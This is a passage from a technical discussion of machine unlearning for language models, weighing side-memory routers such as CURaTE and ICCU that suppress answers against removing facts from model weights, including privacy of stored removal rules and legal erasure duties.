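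Side memories still require a record of removals. CURaTE stores the requests themselves in some form. Pan and Wang state that nobody can recover the original texts from ICCU's rules and centroids, but they do not report trying. In their long stream, 400 rules covered 2,000 questions, so each centroid summarised only about five. A rule that makes a model refuse questions about one private person but answer questions about everyone else has to identify that person in plain language, so anyone who obtained the list of rules would see who had asked to be forgotten.

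Whether suppression is enough depends on why someone wants the fact removed. Suppression can stop users of a hosted model from getting dangerous instructions, as long as the router works reliably and the weights stay private. Under the same conditions, it can stop the model from reproducing a book, though the publisher may also object to the copy that remains in the weights. Suppression also suits disputed or temporary requests, because the operator may have to restore the answer later.

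A side memory is not enough to remove a fact when the operator publishes the weights, because every copy of the model still contains the fact and anyone can run it without the store. It also may not satisfy a person who asks a company to delete personal data, since the company would still hold the data in the weights and would only have stopped showing it. If the law treats such weights as personal data, a router alone would probably not meet a duty to erase.

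A side memory could still be useful in such a case while the person waits. An operator who batches requests could block the answers on the day a request arrives, remove the facts from the weights in the next batch, and then delete the matching entries from the store, which would keep the list of people who had asked for removal short.
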